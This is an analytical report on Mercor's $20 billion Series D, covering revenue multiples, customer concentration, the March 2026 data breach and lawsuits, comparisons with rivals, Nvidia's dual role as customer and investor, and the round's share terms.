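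So the multiple on gross run rate fell from 12 or 13 to 10, a much smaller drop than the one from 20. June 2026 was an unusually strong month, and comparing full quarters relies less on it. The reported run rates imply gross revenue of about $110 million for July to September 2025, the last full quarter before the Series C. Gross revenue for April to June 2026 was about $385 million, if the first quarter followed the path that best fits the half-year total. With each quarter's revenue multiplied by four, the multiple falls from about 23 to 13.

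The fall in the multiple of retained revenue also depends on the margin. At 27% of $750 million, Mercor was keeping about $200 million a year when it closed the Series C, and investors paid 49 times that, compared with about 30 times in July. If Selina's 35% was right, the earlier multiple was only 34. The multiple therefore fell while the price doubled on every measure that can be built from public figures, but the fall could be anywhere from a tenth to a half.

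A lower multiple doesn't necessarily mean a better deal. Investors in a young company pay largely for future growth, and Mercor's growth had slowed. Its run rate grew by a little under 30% a month in mid-2025 and by about 17% a month in the first half of 2026. At the Series B, when Foody claimed growth of more than 50% a month, investors had paid 24 times the gross run rate. A fall in the multiple from 24 to 12 or 13 and then to 10 is roughly what one would expect as a company gets larger and its growth slows.

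### Profit and free cash flow

Mercor has been profitable since its launch, according to Outlook Business. This is unusual for an AI company of its size, but the public figures are few and old. Foody's forecast to Bloomberg for February 2025 implied a profit of 14% of revenue. Sacra reports a profit of $6 million for the first half of 2025. That is about 9% of Mercor's gross revenue for the period, which was probably around $67 million, judging by the run rates of the time.

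No profit figure for 2026 is public. If Mercor still made a profit of 9 to 14% on a gross run rate of $2 billion, it would earn $180 million to $290 million a year, and the $20 billion valuation would be about 70 to 110 times that profit. The true margin could be higher, since Mercor kept more of each dollar than in 2025, or lower, if it spent heavily on engineers, security and acquisitions.

Selina's article uses outsourcing companies as a yardstick. These companies, which run call centres and back offices for other firms, trade at about 14 times the profit that investors expect over the next year. Optimists about Mercor argue that a company with better technology deserves at least twice that multiple. At 28 times profit, a $20 billion company has to earn about $714 million a year. At June's pace, Mercor's retained revenue was about $660 million a year before salaries.

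The price therefore made sense only to someone who expected Mercor to become far larger or far more profitable. Even if Mercor met its forecasts of a $2.8 billion run rate and a 46% margin, it would have to turn 55% of its retained revenue into profit to earn $714 million, the profit at which $20 billion is 28 times earnings. Few companies manage that. A buyer at $20 billion was counting on growth well beyond 2027, or on other investors continuing to pay more than 28 times profit.

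Sacra also says Mercor reportedly had positive free cash flow as of early 2026. Free cash flow is the cash a business's operations bring in, minus what it spends on lasting assets such as equipment. It can differ a good deal from profit at a company like Mercor, which pays its experts every week, while large customers often take a month or more to pay their invoices. At $4 million a day, a 30-day wait would tie up $120 million, and the sum grows with every new project.

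Positive free cash flow during rapid growth suggests that the labs were paying promptly or in advance, or that Mercor's margin was wide enough to cover contractors' pay until the labs paid. In either case, Mercor did not need new investment just to pay its contractors. But the report predates the surge in June, when the strain on cash would have been greatest.

### How rivals were priced

Surge AI is probably the closest comparison. It also sells expert-made training data to the labs, although it tends to deliver finished data sets, while Mercor supplies people. Surge's run rate passed $1 billion in mid-2025, according to Selina, and TechCrunch reported that by September it was in talks to raise money at a $25 billion valuation. That would be 25 times revenue, when Mercor's multiple was between 12 and 20.

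Mercor looks cheap next to Surge on these figures, but Surge's $25 billion valuation was still under discussion. In July 2026, ten months later, The Next Web still described Surge as reportedly raising money near that level. Surge had taken no outside investment when it passed $1 billion in revenue, so no earlier round shows what investors had agreed to pay for it. Its revenue had very likely changed by July, so dividing a 2026 price by 2025 revenue would give a meaningless multiple.

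Scale AI has a firmer price, since Meta's purchase of a stake in June 2025 valued the whole company at about $29 billion. Selina cites reports that Scale's revenue run rate was about to pass $2 billion by the end of 2025, which gives a multiple of 14 or 15. This isn't a fair comparison with Mercor's 10, because the revenue figure comes from six months after the deal, when several large customers had begun to leave. Meta was also paying for the services of Scale's chief executive, while an ordinary investor in Mercor would get nothing similar.

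Handshake competes for the same work but can't be compared in this way, because any valuation of the company also covers its recruiting network of 18 million students and alumni.

Appen, an older, publicly traded data-labelling company that relied on large numbers of low-paid workers doing simple tasks, was worth about $4.5 billion at its peak in 2020. Google, which had provided about 30% of its revenue, stopped being a customer in early 2024. By the time Selina wrote, Appen was worth about $140 million and expected revenue of about $155 million for 2025, a multiple of 0.9. Mercor does more skilled work and was growing when Appen was shrinking, so a multiple near 0.9 would have been far too low for it in July 2026. Appen's multiple still shows how little investors will pay for this kind of revenue once they stop expecting it to last.

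## How dependable the revenue was

Mercor sells almost everything to a small group of customers. A company's **customer concentration** is the share of its revenue that comes from its largest customers. When that share is high, a buyer should normally pay less for the same revenue.

Suppose two laundries each take in $1 million a year, one from 200 restaurants and the other from two hotels, and every customer has a one-in-ten chance of leaving within the year. Each laundry should expect to lose an average of $100,000 of sales a year. The one serving restaurants will lose close to that every year and can plan for it. The one serving hotels will lose nothing in most years, but in about one year in five it will lose at least half its sales while still owing rent and wages. The hotels know this, so either can demand a discount that no single restaurant would get.

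### Who was paying

About 91% of Mercor's $614 million in gross revenue for the first half of 2026 came from makers of AI foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, according to financial documents that The Information saw. All other customers brought in about $55 million. Mercor told potential investors that its top customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as newer labs such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab.

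The Information's 91% figure covers all the foundation model makers that buy from Mercor, though some summaries of the story attribute it to OpenAI and Anthropic alone. No public source gives any single customer's share. The largest could account for half of Mercor's revenue, or five could account for about 18% each. An even split would be safer, but several labs could still cut their orders together. They follow one another's methods closely, so if one found a cheap substitute for human graders, others would probably adopt it too. Many also pay for training with investors' money, so a sharp fall in AI funding would probably reduce several labs' orders at once.

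The orders can also be short. In November 2025, Business Insider reported that Musen, a large Mercor project for Meta, had ended abruptly. One contractor had heard repeatedly that the client was happy and had extended the work to the end of the year. Mercor offered some workers places on another project, and two of them said the tasks looked similar, so the company may have lost little revenue. Even so, the episode fits The Information's early 2025 warning against treating AI start-ups' revenue like that of older business software companies.

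Mercor's revenue run rate probably passed $1 billion in early 2026. Quinn puts it at half that level in September 2025, and Foody describes it doubling later. Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026), however, cites a person familiar with the company who said the run rate had passed $1 billion that September. If that were right, Mercor's revenue would have fallen sharply soon afterward. It would have billed $83 million in September and, given the year's total of about $361 million, could have billed only about $49 million a month from October to December, a drop of two-fifths.

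### What losing one customer would do

No customer's share of Mercor's revenue is public, so the 20% and 30% shares in this example are assumptions. The example uses June's gross run rate of $2 billion, of which Mercor keeps 33%, and a fixed valuation of $20 billion.

| | No loss | Loses a 20% customer | Loses a 30% customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross run rate | $2 billion | $1.6 billion | $1.4 billion |
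| Retained run rate | $660 million | $528 million | $462 million |
| Multiple of gross revenue | 10 | 12.5 | 14 |
| Multiple of retained revenue | 30 | 38 | 43 |
| Valuation at an unchanged multiple | $20 billion | $16 billion | $14 billion |

The bottom row is probably too optimistic, since investors who had just seen a large customer leave would be unlikely to keep paying 30 times retained revenue. However, the table could overstate the loss of retained revenue, because the biggest customers often negotiate the lowest fees. If Mercor kept only 25% of what the 30% customer paid, it would lose $150 million of retained revenue instead of $198 million.

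If Mercor lost a large customer, its profit would fall much faster than its revenue. It can stop paying contractors when a project ends, but it still has to pay its engineers and its rent. At the 9 to 14% profit margin of early 2025, June's revenue pace would produce a profit of $180 million to $280 million a year. Losing a 20% customer would reduce that profit by $132 million, or roughly half to three-quarters. Losing a 30% customer could wipe out the whole profit until Mercor cut its own costs.

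If Mercor grew at just under 6% a month, the pace its forecast for the rest of 2026 required, it would take about four months to replace a customer that provided 20% of its revenue and about six to replace one that provided 30%. Most of that growth would have to come from the remaining labs, however, which would make Mercor even more dependent on them.

### The breach of March 2026

Mercor lost a large customer in the spring, after hackers got into its systems through LiteLLM, a free software package that developers use to connect their programs to AI services. A hacking group called TeamPCP had planted code in LiteLLM that collected passwords and access keys, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). The code was available for only hours, but developers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day, and Mercor said it was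 one of thousands of companies affected.

Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected experts, says the intruder had access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. Removing a bad package does not cancel the keys it has already stolen, which may be why the access lasted days longer than the bad code did. The letter also says that Mercor "quickly detected and blocked the activity", but "quickly" is generous because the activity may have gone on for most of a week.

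Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. A lawsuit described by the plaintiffs' law firm in Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach* cites press reports for a breakdown:

- about 211 gigabytes of candidate records, including Social Security numbers
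- about 3 terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents
- about 939 gigabytes of source code and internal systems data

Nobody has publicly verified these amounts, and an extortion gang has every reason to exaggerate them.

The danger for the experts is identity theft, while the labs worried about revealing their training plans to competitors. A set of rubrics for legal briefs, for example, can show which skills a lab is trying to teach its model and how it measures them. OpenAI and Anthropic both opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

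Mercor (2026) said in a public update on 25 June that it had completed its inquiry with help from outside investigators, including Google's security firm Mandiant. It said the effect on customer information was "very limited" because many customers run the work on their own platforms. It also said that only "a very limited subset" of nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected.

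The comparison with five million is not very informative, because the subset could be a tiny share of everyone who ever signed up and still include much of the active workforce. The Next Web had reported in April that a class action covered more than 40,000 people, which is under 1% of five million but more than the roughly 30,000 Mercor was paying each week in May. On customer data, the behaviour of OpenAI and Anthropic is better evidence than Mercor's wording, because Mercor gave each customer the findings that concerned it and these two labs kept buying.

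### Meta and the lawsuits

Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely after a data breach, and contractors on its projects could no longer log hours, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach Puts AI Industry* (2026). OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated. Meta has since said that it ended the relationship after a security review, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, an undated report from after Mercor's June update.

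That is hard to reconcile with Mercor's statement in the update that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us". Both statements can be true only if Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab or left out a customer that had already stopped working with it.

Contractors had filed at least seven class actions by late April. Some of the claims concern security, and others concern how Mercor runs its business. Plaintiffs say the company monitored contractors' computers, shared the results with clients, and used recorded job interviews to train AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*. They also say that how it handled background checks broke federal rules. Mercor disputes what it calls "speculative claims".

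The claims about monitoring and interviews could matter more to a long-term investor than the breach. A settlement is a one-time payment, but a ruling against computer monitoring would force Mercor to find another way to check the hours it bills for.

How much Mercor might have to pay depends mostly on how many people a court lets into the case. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on background checks, allows $100 to $1,000 per person for a wilful violation. For 40,000 people, the total would be $4 million to $40 million, and the higher figure is about three weeks of retained revenue at June's pace. If the class included all five million people in Mercor's network, the minimum would be $500 million. A class that large seems unlikely, partly because the plaintiffs would have to show that Mercor had mishandled a report on each person.

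Mercor's agreement with its workers also sends disputes to private arbitration, which may keep many workers out of the class actions. ClaimsHero's *Mercor data breach claim*, a law firm's recruiting page, invites contractors to bring individual claims in a coordinated campaign. Companies usually pay most of the arbitrator's fees, so thousands of small claims can be expensive even for a company that wins them. The firm was still signing people up in early December 2026, and no ruling or settlement had become public.

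### Fraud and false identities

A lab that buys expert work relies on Mercor to know who is doing it, and a Forbes report raises doubts about whether Mercor does. Former employees told Forbes that the lead manager on the Anthropic account had recruited his father and brother as experts and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. Colleagues noticed in December 2025, when contractors' pay on several projects exceeded what Mercor had billed Anthropic. Mercor fired the manager and said it had recovered the money at no cost to customers.

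Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor* adds that Mercor had no payroll system that could make daily payouts, so the manager often paid contractors through the payment app Venmo and recorded the payments as special bonuses. A former employee said this was an open secret for most of 2025, while Mercor said its co-founders had not known. The former employee also said that the manager's father had done most of the work on a project requiring doctoral-level computer science. If so, some of the money paid for real work, but it was done by someone Mercor had not selected through its normal screening.

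Forbes reported that employees also suspected North Korean operatives of using stolen credentials to get past identity checks and work for Mercor, but this is unconfirmed. The bonus payments were small compared with revenue of hundreds of millions of dollars, and Anthropic has not publicly reduced its work with Mercor over either report.

### The Appen precedent

Appen, the Australian data-labelling company whose value peaked at about $4.5 billion in 2020, also depended on a few large technology companies. It reported revenue of $447 million in 2021, $388 million in 2022 and $273 million in 2023. In January 2024, it told the Australian stock exchange that Google was ending its contract and that all work would stop by 19 March. Google had paid Appen $82.8 million in 2023, or 30% of Appen's revenue.

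The company's revenue had already fallen by 39% in two years, and its shares had lost most of their value, before Google, its biggest customer, gave notice, although people often blame the decline on losing Google. Several other large customers had been cutting their orders over the same period. This suggests that a general change in what labs want to buy could be more dangerous to Mercor than losing any one lab.

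Mercor and Appen both sell project work to a handful of far richer firms that can stop ordering at short notice. After direct costs, Appen kept 26% of what Google paid it, close to Mercor's 2025 gross margin of about 27%.

Mercor and Appen differ most in the kind of work they supply. Many suppliers could find people to label pictures or rate search results, but it is harder to find a few hundred surgeons who can write a good rubric. Labs also moved their spending away from Appen's kind of work and towards Mercor's. This favours Mercor for now, but the industry changed the kind of human data it wanted within about three years. An investor at a $20 billion valuation needs demand for the current kind to last longer than that.

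### Evidence that demand will last

The best evidence that Mercor's revenue was dependable is its growth after the breach. Mercor lost Meta, which The Next Web calls a big customer at the time, and its other large customers had an obvious reason to leave. Yet revenue in June was nearly double the monthly average for January to May. Two years earlier, according to The Information, Mercor's gross revenue was $10 million.

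The remaining labs wanted Mercor's experts enough to put up with a serious security failure. The Next Web suggests that they may have stayed out of loyalty or because nobody else could supply training data on this scale. A lack of alternatives would protect Mercor only until its competitors grew. Losing a customer could still be harmful, since Meta's share of revenue is unknown and its loss coincided with a surge in orders from other labs. If those orders had been flat, a similar loss would have reduced revenue.

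Mercor may also come to depend less on the labs. Foody argued in November that ordinary companies will increasingly take open models, which anyone can download, and train them further for their own work. That requires knowledge no public model has, such as how a particular insurer handles a disputed claim. An insurer could hire Mercor to turn its claims procedure into an eval, measure how often an AI agent gets the procedure wrong, and train the agent on the cases it fails. Foody said large technology companies, open-model developers, AI application makers and Fortune 500 companies were already adopting these services.

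He gave no revenue share for them, and two of his four groups overlap with the foundation model makers in the 91%. Nvidia, for instance, bought data from Mercor to develop its own open models. It spent tens of millions of dollars with Mercor in one quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Weighs Investment in Round Valuing Mercor at $20 Billion* (2026).

At June's run rate, the 9% of revenue from other customers was worth about $180 million a year. That revenue would have to grow to about $607 million to bring the labs' share down to 75%, even if the labs' spending stayed flat. If the labs' spending doubled, it would have to exceed $1.2 billion. The case for enterprise demand is plausible, but in 2026 it rested mostly on forecasts.

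### Could the labs manage without Mercor?

A lab could hire its own experts instead of using Mercor. Foody said in 2025 that many labs wanted to do this to protect their data. A lab that did it well would also save Mercor's share of the bill, about a third.

Meta's experience in 2026 suggests that producing training data in-house is harder than it sounds. The company drafted some of its elite engineers into labelling data, and by June its 6,500-person Applied AI unit was in open revolt, according to *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026). Meta also recorded employees' mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI, but paused that programme in June because sensitive data had been left exposed, according to *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026). Doing the work in-house had therefore not protected the data either. Both schemes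 relied on existing employees, though, and a lab that recruited outside doctors and lawyers and paid them well might have far less trouble.

Moving work to another supplier is easier. OpenAI confirmed within days of Meta's investment in Scale that it was phasing Scale out, but Metz reported that Scale had met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs. Mercor is probably more important to its main customers than Scale was to OpenAI, and would take longer to replace. Besides Mercor, Nvidia already buys from Scale and from Turing, another data supplier, so it could shift orders without finding a new supplier.

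Labs might also need fewer hours of human work. Once a lawyer has written a rubric, a lab can use it to mark thousands of attempts, so Mercor's revenue depends on labs continuing to want new tasks. Stronger models can draft some of those tasks and check some of the answers. Foody expects the need for specialised knowledge to grow as models improve, and points to more than 800 American occupations with work that nobody has yet turned into tests. But he also says that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries, and that the expense pays for itself. If AI can take over that much of Mercor's own work, labs will presumably try using it for the work they buy from Mercor.

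In the near term, the labs are more likely to bargain than to leave, because building an expert network takes time and they need only a competing quote to ask for a discount. If every customer won a 6% price cut and contractors' pay stayed the same, Mercor would lose $120 million a year of retained revenue at June's pace, almost as much as if it lost a customer that accounted for 20% of revenue.

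## The investors: who was expected and who took part

An unidentified investor sent Mercor the first written offer at $20 billion. The investor's name was not public when Dina wrote about the talks on 10 July, and no later report appears to have revealed it. The name would help outsiders judge the price, since a bid from an existing shareholder is weaker evidence of Mercor's value than one from a new investor.

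The first reports naming potential investors appeared on 19 August, when The Information, citing a person with knowledge of the process, reported that Nvidia had discussed investing at the $20 billion valuation. 董's Chinese account of the same story, *英伟达拟入股AI数据供应商Mercor，后者估值达200亿美元*, said General Catalyst, a shareholder since Mercor's first round in 2023, was in talks to lead the new round. PYMNTS noted that The Information could not learn how much Nvidia might invest or how large the round would be.

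By then nearly six weeks had passed since the term sheet became news, and Mercor apparently still had no settled lead investor. General Catalyst may have written the July offer and spent the time negotiating it, or another firm may have written it and later withdrawn or lost the lead. The delay makes a change of bidder slightly more likely, because an investor that has put a price in writing usually wants an answer within days or weeks.

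### Nvidia as customer and investor

Nvidia makes the chips that most AI models run on, but it also trains its own models, called Nemotron, which anyone can download. Mercor supplies some of the training data. Nvidia spent tens of millions of dollars on that data in the quarter before the August report, according to PYMNTS, and the amount had been growing as Nvidia put more effort into Nemotron. 董 adds that several Mercor employees spent almost all their time on Nvidia's work, and that Mercor's experts' tasks include programming Nvidia's chips.

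Nvidia confirms in its own documents that it used Mercor's data, but doesn't disclose what it paid. In the model card for Nemotron 3 Ultra, released on 4 June, which describes how the model was built, NVIDIA (2026) lists a purchased set of "Terminal Bench-like Tasks from Mercor". Terminal-Bench is a public test in which an AI agent completes tasks by typing commands into a computer, so Nvidia was apparently buying practice material for that kind of test. Nvidia also used DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open model, to generate further examples of an agent using search tools, starting from "Mercor Data". For the smaller Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, released on 11 August, NVIDIA (2026) lists a private dataset called "Mercor SWE-AgentsV1", where SWE presumably stands for software engineering.

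Neither card gives the size or price of the Mercor data. Most of the other post-training entries are synthetic (AI-generated), and data from Turing and Scale also appears. Nvidia also has an in-house data team, according to 董, so it could probably have managed without Mercor.

In 2024, Nvidia joined a funding round that valued Scale, another of its data suppliers, at $14 billion. That makes it hard to accept 董's description of Mercor as Nvidia's first major bet on data services, unless the Scale stake was too small to count as major. The Scale investment did well on paper, since Meta's deal a year later valued Scale at about twice as much.

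Nvidia also has an ordinary commercial reason to want Mercor to succeed. It gives Nemotron away and designs it to run on Nvidia hardware. An insurer that adapts Nemotron to its own claims work will need chips, which Nvidia sells, and evals, which Mercor sells. Foody described much the same division of labour in November, with model builders and compute providers supplying the foundation and Mercor supplying the data and evaluation.

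Mercor could also lose customers because of Nvidia's investment. Google decided to leave Scale after Meta bought into it, and Nvidia's Nemotron competes with other developers' models. But Meta took 49% of Scale, while Nvidia would own less than 4% of Mercor even if it had supplied all $750 million of the round. A small shareholder can still negotiate for access to company information, and no one has published what Nvidia is entitled to see.

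### Is this circular financing?

In **circular financing**, a company invests in a business it trades with, and the investment comes back to it as sales or supports the value of its stake. Suppose a brewery invests $100,000 in a pub, and the pub spends $80,000 of it on the brewery's beer. The brewery can report $80,000 of sales, but it supplied the money for them. Critics have called Nvidia's investments in cloud companies circular in this way. In 2026 Nvidia put $2 billion each into CoreWeave and Nebius, according to 董, and both are large buyers of its chips.

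In Mercor's case, Nvidia is the customer. Nvidia's investment would return to it only if Mercor spent the money on Nvidia's products, which it seems to do only indirectly. Mercor spends heavily on running AI models, and most models run on Nvidia chips, but it presumably pays a model developer or a cloud company, and only part of that money reaches Nvidia. According to 董, Nvidia invested $18.6 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds in the quarter to April 2026. Mercor's whole round is small by comparison, at 4% of that amount.

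The more serious worry is that Nvidia's orders raise the revenue on which investors price its stake. For that to distort Mercor's valuation, four things would have to be true:

1. Nvidia provides a noticeable share of Mercor's revenue.
2. Investors multiply total revenue to get a price, without discounting orders from a shareholder.
3. Nvidia orders more than it would if it owned no shares.
4. The extra value of its shares is worth more to Nvidia than the extra orders cost.

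Nvidia's share of revenue can only be estimated roughly, because "tens of millions" could mean from $20 million to about $90 million. If the quarter was April to June, Mercor's gross revenue for it was about $385 million, and the $20 billion valuation was about 13 times that revenue annualised.

| Nvidia's payments in the quarter | Share of Mercor's gross revenue | Part of the $20 billion valuation, in proportion |
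|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 5% | $1.0 billion |
| $50 million | 13% | $2.6 billion |
| $90 million | 23% | $4.7 billion |

Nvidia was a significant customer, but even at the top of the range, most of Mercor's revenue came from elsewhere. It is not known whether investors discounted Nvidia's orders. Mercor publicised only total revenue, but anyone investing a large sum could have asked for a breakdown by customer.

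Little evidence suggests that Nvidia padded its orders. It was buying Mercor's data before the August talks became public, for a model released in June, and is not known to have owned any Mercor shares at the time. Padding the orders then would have increased Mercor's revenue and raised the price Nvidia later had to pay for its shares. Nvidia has an incentive to inflate Mercor's revenue only once it owns the stock, and doing so would affect the next valuation rather than the $20 billion one.

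Even then, the incentive is weak. Suppose Nvidia ordered an extra $10 million of data each quarter that it didn't need. At 13 times revenue, the additional $40 million a year would add $520 million to Mercor's valuation. If Nvidia had bought the entire round, its 3.75% stake would have gained under $20 million, less than half of the $40 million it spent. To break even, it would need about 7.7% of Mercor, which would cost around $1.5 billion at the November price.

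A single quarter of extra orders would look better on paper. If investors mistook $10 million of orders for a lasting increase, the orders would add the same $520 million, and Nvidia would need a stake of only about 2% to break even. But it would have to sell its shares before the orders stopped, which is difficult with a private company.

More plausibly, the stake influences close decisions. If Mercor and Turing quoted similar prices for similar work, Nvidia might choose Mercor because it owns part of the company. That would move some revenue from one supplier to another, but none of it would be fake, since the data is normally worth something to Nvidia.

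Much of this depends on the size of Nvidia's investment. With $50 million in the round, Nvidia would own 0.25% of Mercor and gain $2.5 million from each $1 billion rise in the valuation, which is hardly enough to distort a purchasing decision. With $500 million, it would gain $25 million. Without knowing the size of the investment, outsiders also can't tell whether Nvidia matters more to Mercor as a customer or as a source of capital. If it is important as both, Mercor could lose a large customer and a willing investor at the same time if Nvidia decided to scale back Nemotron.

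### The names announced in November

Foody named 13 participants when he announced the Series D. They fall into three groups, similar to those in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026).

| Group | Participants |
|---|---|
| Returning venture firms | Benchmark, Felicis, General Catalyst |
| New financial investors | Fundomo, G Squared, Glade Brook Capital, Sapphire Ventures, StepStone Group, XTX Ventures, funds managed by affiliates of Apollo |
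| Companies | Nvidia, Salesforce, Zoom |

"New" here means only that Mercor's earlier announcements did not name them. Some may already have held a few shares.

Nvidia and General Catalyst, the two investors reported in August, both took part. The Information's source was therefore right that Nvidia's interest was serious. It is unclear from the announcement whether General Catalyst led the round.

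The seven new financial investors are the best evidence that the $20 billion valuation was not just existing shareholders marking up their own stock. All seven accepted that price, and none is known to have had an earlier stake to protect. The strength of this evidence depends on how much each invested, which is not public. If the three returning firms supplied $600 million and the other ten investors shared the remaining $150 million, the long list would make outside demand look stronger than it was.

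Mercor's forecasts help to explain why new investors might accept the price. According to 董, Mercor made a small operating profit in 2025 and told potential investors to expect operating profits of $226 million in 2026 and $1.7 billion in 2027. The $20 billion valuation is 88 times the 2026 forecast but only 12 times the 2027 forecast, which would be cheap for a company growing that fast. However, the 2027 forecast is very ambitious. At the 46% gross margin Mercor predicted for that year, gross revenue of about $3.7 billion would leave $1.7 billion before salaries, software and rent, so Mercor would need well over $3.7 billion to meet the forecast. It billed $614 million in the first half of 2026.

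Jai Das, the president of Sapphire Ventures, gave Riley a reason to expect such growth. Like Foody, Das expects other companies to follow the labs as open models become good enough to build on, and he argues that Mercor's years of work with the labs are hard to replicate. Nvidia is making the same bet with Nemotron. Das was speaking as an investor on the day of the announcement, so his comments are better evidence of what Sapphire expected from its investment than of whether those expectations will be met.

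Salesforce has an unusual interest in Mercor because it now owns part of a company that trains agents on copies of its own sales software, which Deeptune recreated. Agents that handle the software well could make it more useful to customers, but they could also reduce the number of people who need a paid account. Salesforce might want to follow that risk closely. Zoom's reasons are harder to guess. Neither company has been publicly identified as a Mercor customer, but if either buys from Mercor, its orders raise the same question as Nvidia's.

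The November list omits Robinhood Ventures, the new investor that Foody named in the Series C, as well as DST Global and Menlo Ventures, which joined the Series B. They may still have taken part, because Foody introduced the 13 names with the word "including". The Series C list was incomplete, since it left out USVC. A firm that didn't buy more shares could also have kept the ones it had.

### The unnamed lead

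Riley noted that Mercor did not name a lead investor. The omission is unusual for the company, whose four earlier rounds each had a publicly known lead.

A lead investor negotiates the terms and usually examines the company's accounts and contracts more thoroughly than anyone else to judge whether the price is fair. It often takes a board seat too. The other investors typically sign the same documents and rely heavily on the lead's review. Anyone using the $20 billion valuation as evidence of Mercor's worth would want to know who the lead was and whether it already owned shares.

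The round may have had a lead investor even though none was named. Two firms may have shared the role, or the lead may have asked for no special mention. Alternatively, Mercor could have set the price itself, using the July term sheet as a benchmark, and offered shares to any investor willing to pay it, as a company in high demand can sometimes do. Foody's list is alphabetical, so the order of the names doesn't indicate a lead.

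General Catalyst is still the most likely candidate to have led the round, since it was reportedly negotiating in August to lead it and did take part. Mercor would also have had a reason not to advertise this, because General Catalyst would have been the second existing investor in a row to set the price, after Felicis in the Series C. A well-known outside firm seems less likely to have led, because companies usually want to announce that a respected new investor set the price.

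## How the talks ended

On 10 November 2026, Mercor announced a $750 million Series D at a $20 billion valuation. Foody wrote that the round included an employee tender, an organised sale of shares that staff already own. He said the funding would speed up work on evals and post-training, the further training of a model that already has general abilities. It would also pay for more environments in which agents can practise.

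Much of this is meant for customers outside the AI labs. Mercor's fundraising materials listed the financial firms Ramp, Blue Owl and Citi as customers, according to 茄子. The materials also included a forecast that AI start-ups and large companies would together bring in more revenue than foundation model makers by 2028. Customers other than the labs accounted for 9% of revenue in the first half of 2026, so revenue from them would have to grow tenfold to overtake revenue from the labs, even if the labs' spending stayed flat.

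### When investors set the price

According to Nieva, Mercor had expected to close the round by the end of July. It announced the round in November, more than three months later, and raised 50% more than the $500 million it had sought. No source gives a reason for the gap. Companies often announce a round well after they have the money, so the November date doesn't show when the deal closed.

Corporate filings suggest that much of the deal was done in the summer. An American company amends its certificate of incorporation before issuing a new class of preferred stock. The certificate is a public document that lists each class of shares with its original price and rights. Forge Global, a marketplace for private companies' shares, draws on these certificates for its page *Mercor IPO*.

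| Class of stock | Date | Amount | Price per share | Company valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series C | 27 October 2025 | $350 million | $713.77 | $10 billion |
| Series C-1 | 15 July 2026 | $23.7 million | $914.64 | $14.2 billion |
| Series D-1 | 6 August 2026 | $500 million | $1,272.25 | $20 billion |
| Series D-2 | 6 August 2026 | $50.1 million | $848.16 | $20 billion |

The D-1 stock matches the July reports almost exactly, and the certificate is dated about a week after the expected close. The certificate is good evidence that Mercor and its investors had agreed on a price. It is weaker evidence that the investors had paid, although companies usually amend their certificates just before the first payments.

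On 19 August, 13 days after the date on the D-1 stock, PYMNTS relayed the report of Nvidia's talks. Either the report's information was slightly old, or Nvidia was discussing a later part of a round that had already begun. Companies commonly close with the first investors and keep selling shares at the same price for a few months. Either way, the July bidder is less likely to have dropped out than the August reports alone would suggest.

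The certificates also show that the $20 billion valuation did not depend on unusual protection for the buyers, a question left open in July. Both the Series C and the D-1 stock carry a liquidation preference equal to the original investment. Neither is "participating", so in a sale the holders must choose between taking their money back and taking their share of the proceeds. These are ordinary terms, so it is fair to compare the $20 billion valuation with the earlier $10 billion.

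### New capital and the tender

In a tender, investors buy shares from existing shareholders, so the company receives no money and its share count does not change. Suppose a Mercor engineer owns 1,000 shares. They are worth about $1.27 million at the D-1 price, but there is no public market for them. If the engineer sells 200 in a tender at that price, an investor pays the engineer about $254,000 before tax.

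Companies run tenders mainly to keep staff who might otherwise leave for an employer whose shares they can sell. A tender also lets investors buy a larger stake than the company wants to issue in new stock. Employees' sales are weak evidence of what they think of the company's prospects, since someone with nearly all their savings in one start-up has good reason to sell some shares at any price that seems fair.

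Mercor has not said how the $750 million divides between the tender and new capital, as Riley noted. It has not identified the sellers either, according to EconoTimes' *Mercor’s $750 Million Series D Doubles Valuation to $20 Billion* (2026). The table shows two possible splits, assuming $20 billion is the post-money valuation and everyone paid the same price per share.

| | All new capital | $250 million of it tender |
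|---|---|---|
| Cash Mercor receives | $750 million | $500 million |
| Cash employees receive | None | $250 million |
| Pre-money valuation | $19.25 billion | $19.5 billion |
| Buyers' share of the company | 3.75% | 3.75% |

The buyers end up with the same share because they spend $750 million on a $20 billion company either way. In the second case, they get 2.5% of the company as new stock and 1.25% from employees. The pre-money valuation is higher because less of the $20 billion is new cash. If the employees had accepted 20% less per share, as sellers of ordinary stock sometimes do, the buyers would own about 4.1%.

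The second case is probably closer to what happened. Forge lists $550 million of Series D stock, which leaves almost exactly $200 million of the announced total unexplained. A tender of that size would account for the rest. The tender could also have been $250 million, if Mercor left the $50 million of D-2 stock out of its total. The D-2 price is two-thirds of the D-1 price, which typically happens when earlier lenders convert their loans into shares at an agreed discount. If so, Mercor already had the $50 million.

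Mercor may instead have sold more new shares after 20 August, when Forge last updated its page. Nasdaq Private Market's *Mercor Stock* still showed $500 million for the round in late October, but this is only weak evidence against later sales because that page leaves out the D-2 stock.

At June's pace, Mercor would keep about $660 million a year after paying contractors. The $250 million difference between $500 million and $750 million would equal more than four months of that retained revenue.

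### Why the share price did not double

A company's valuation can double without doubling the price of each share, because the later valuation also counts shares that did not exist before.

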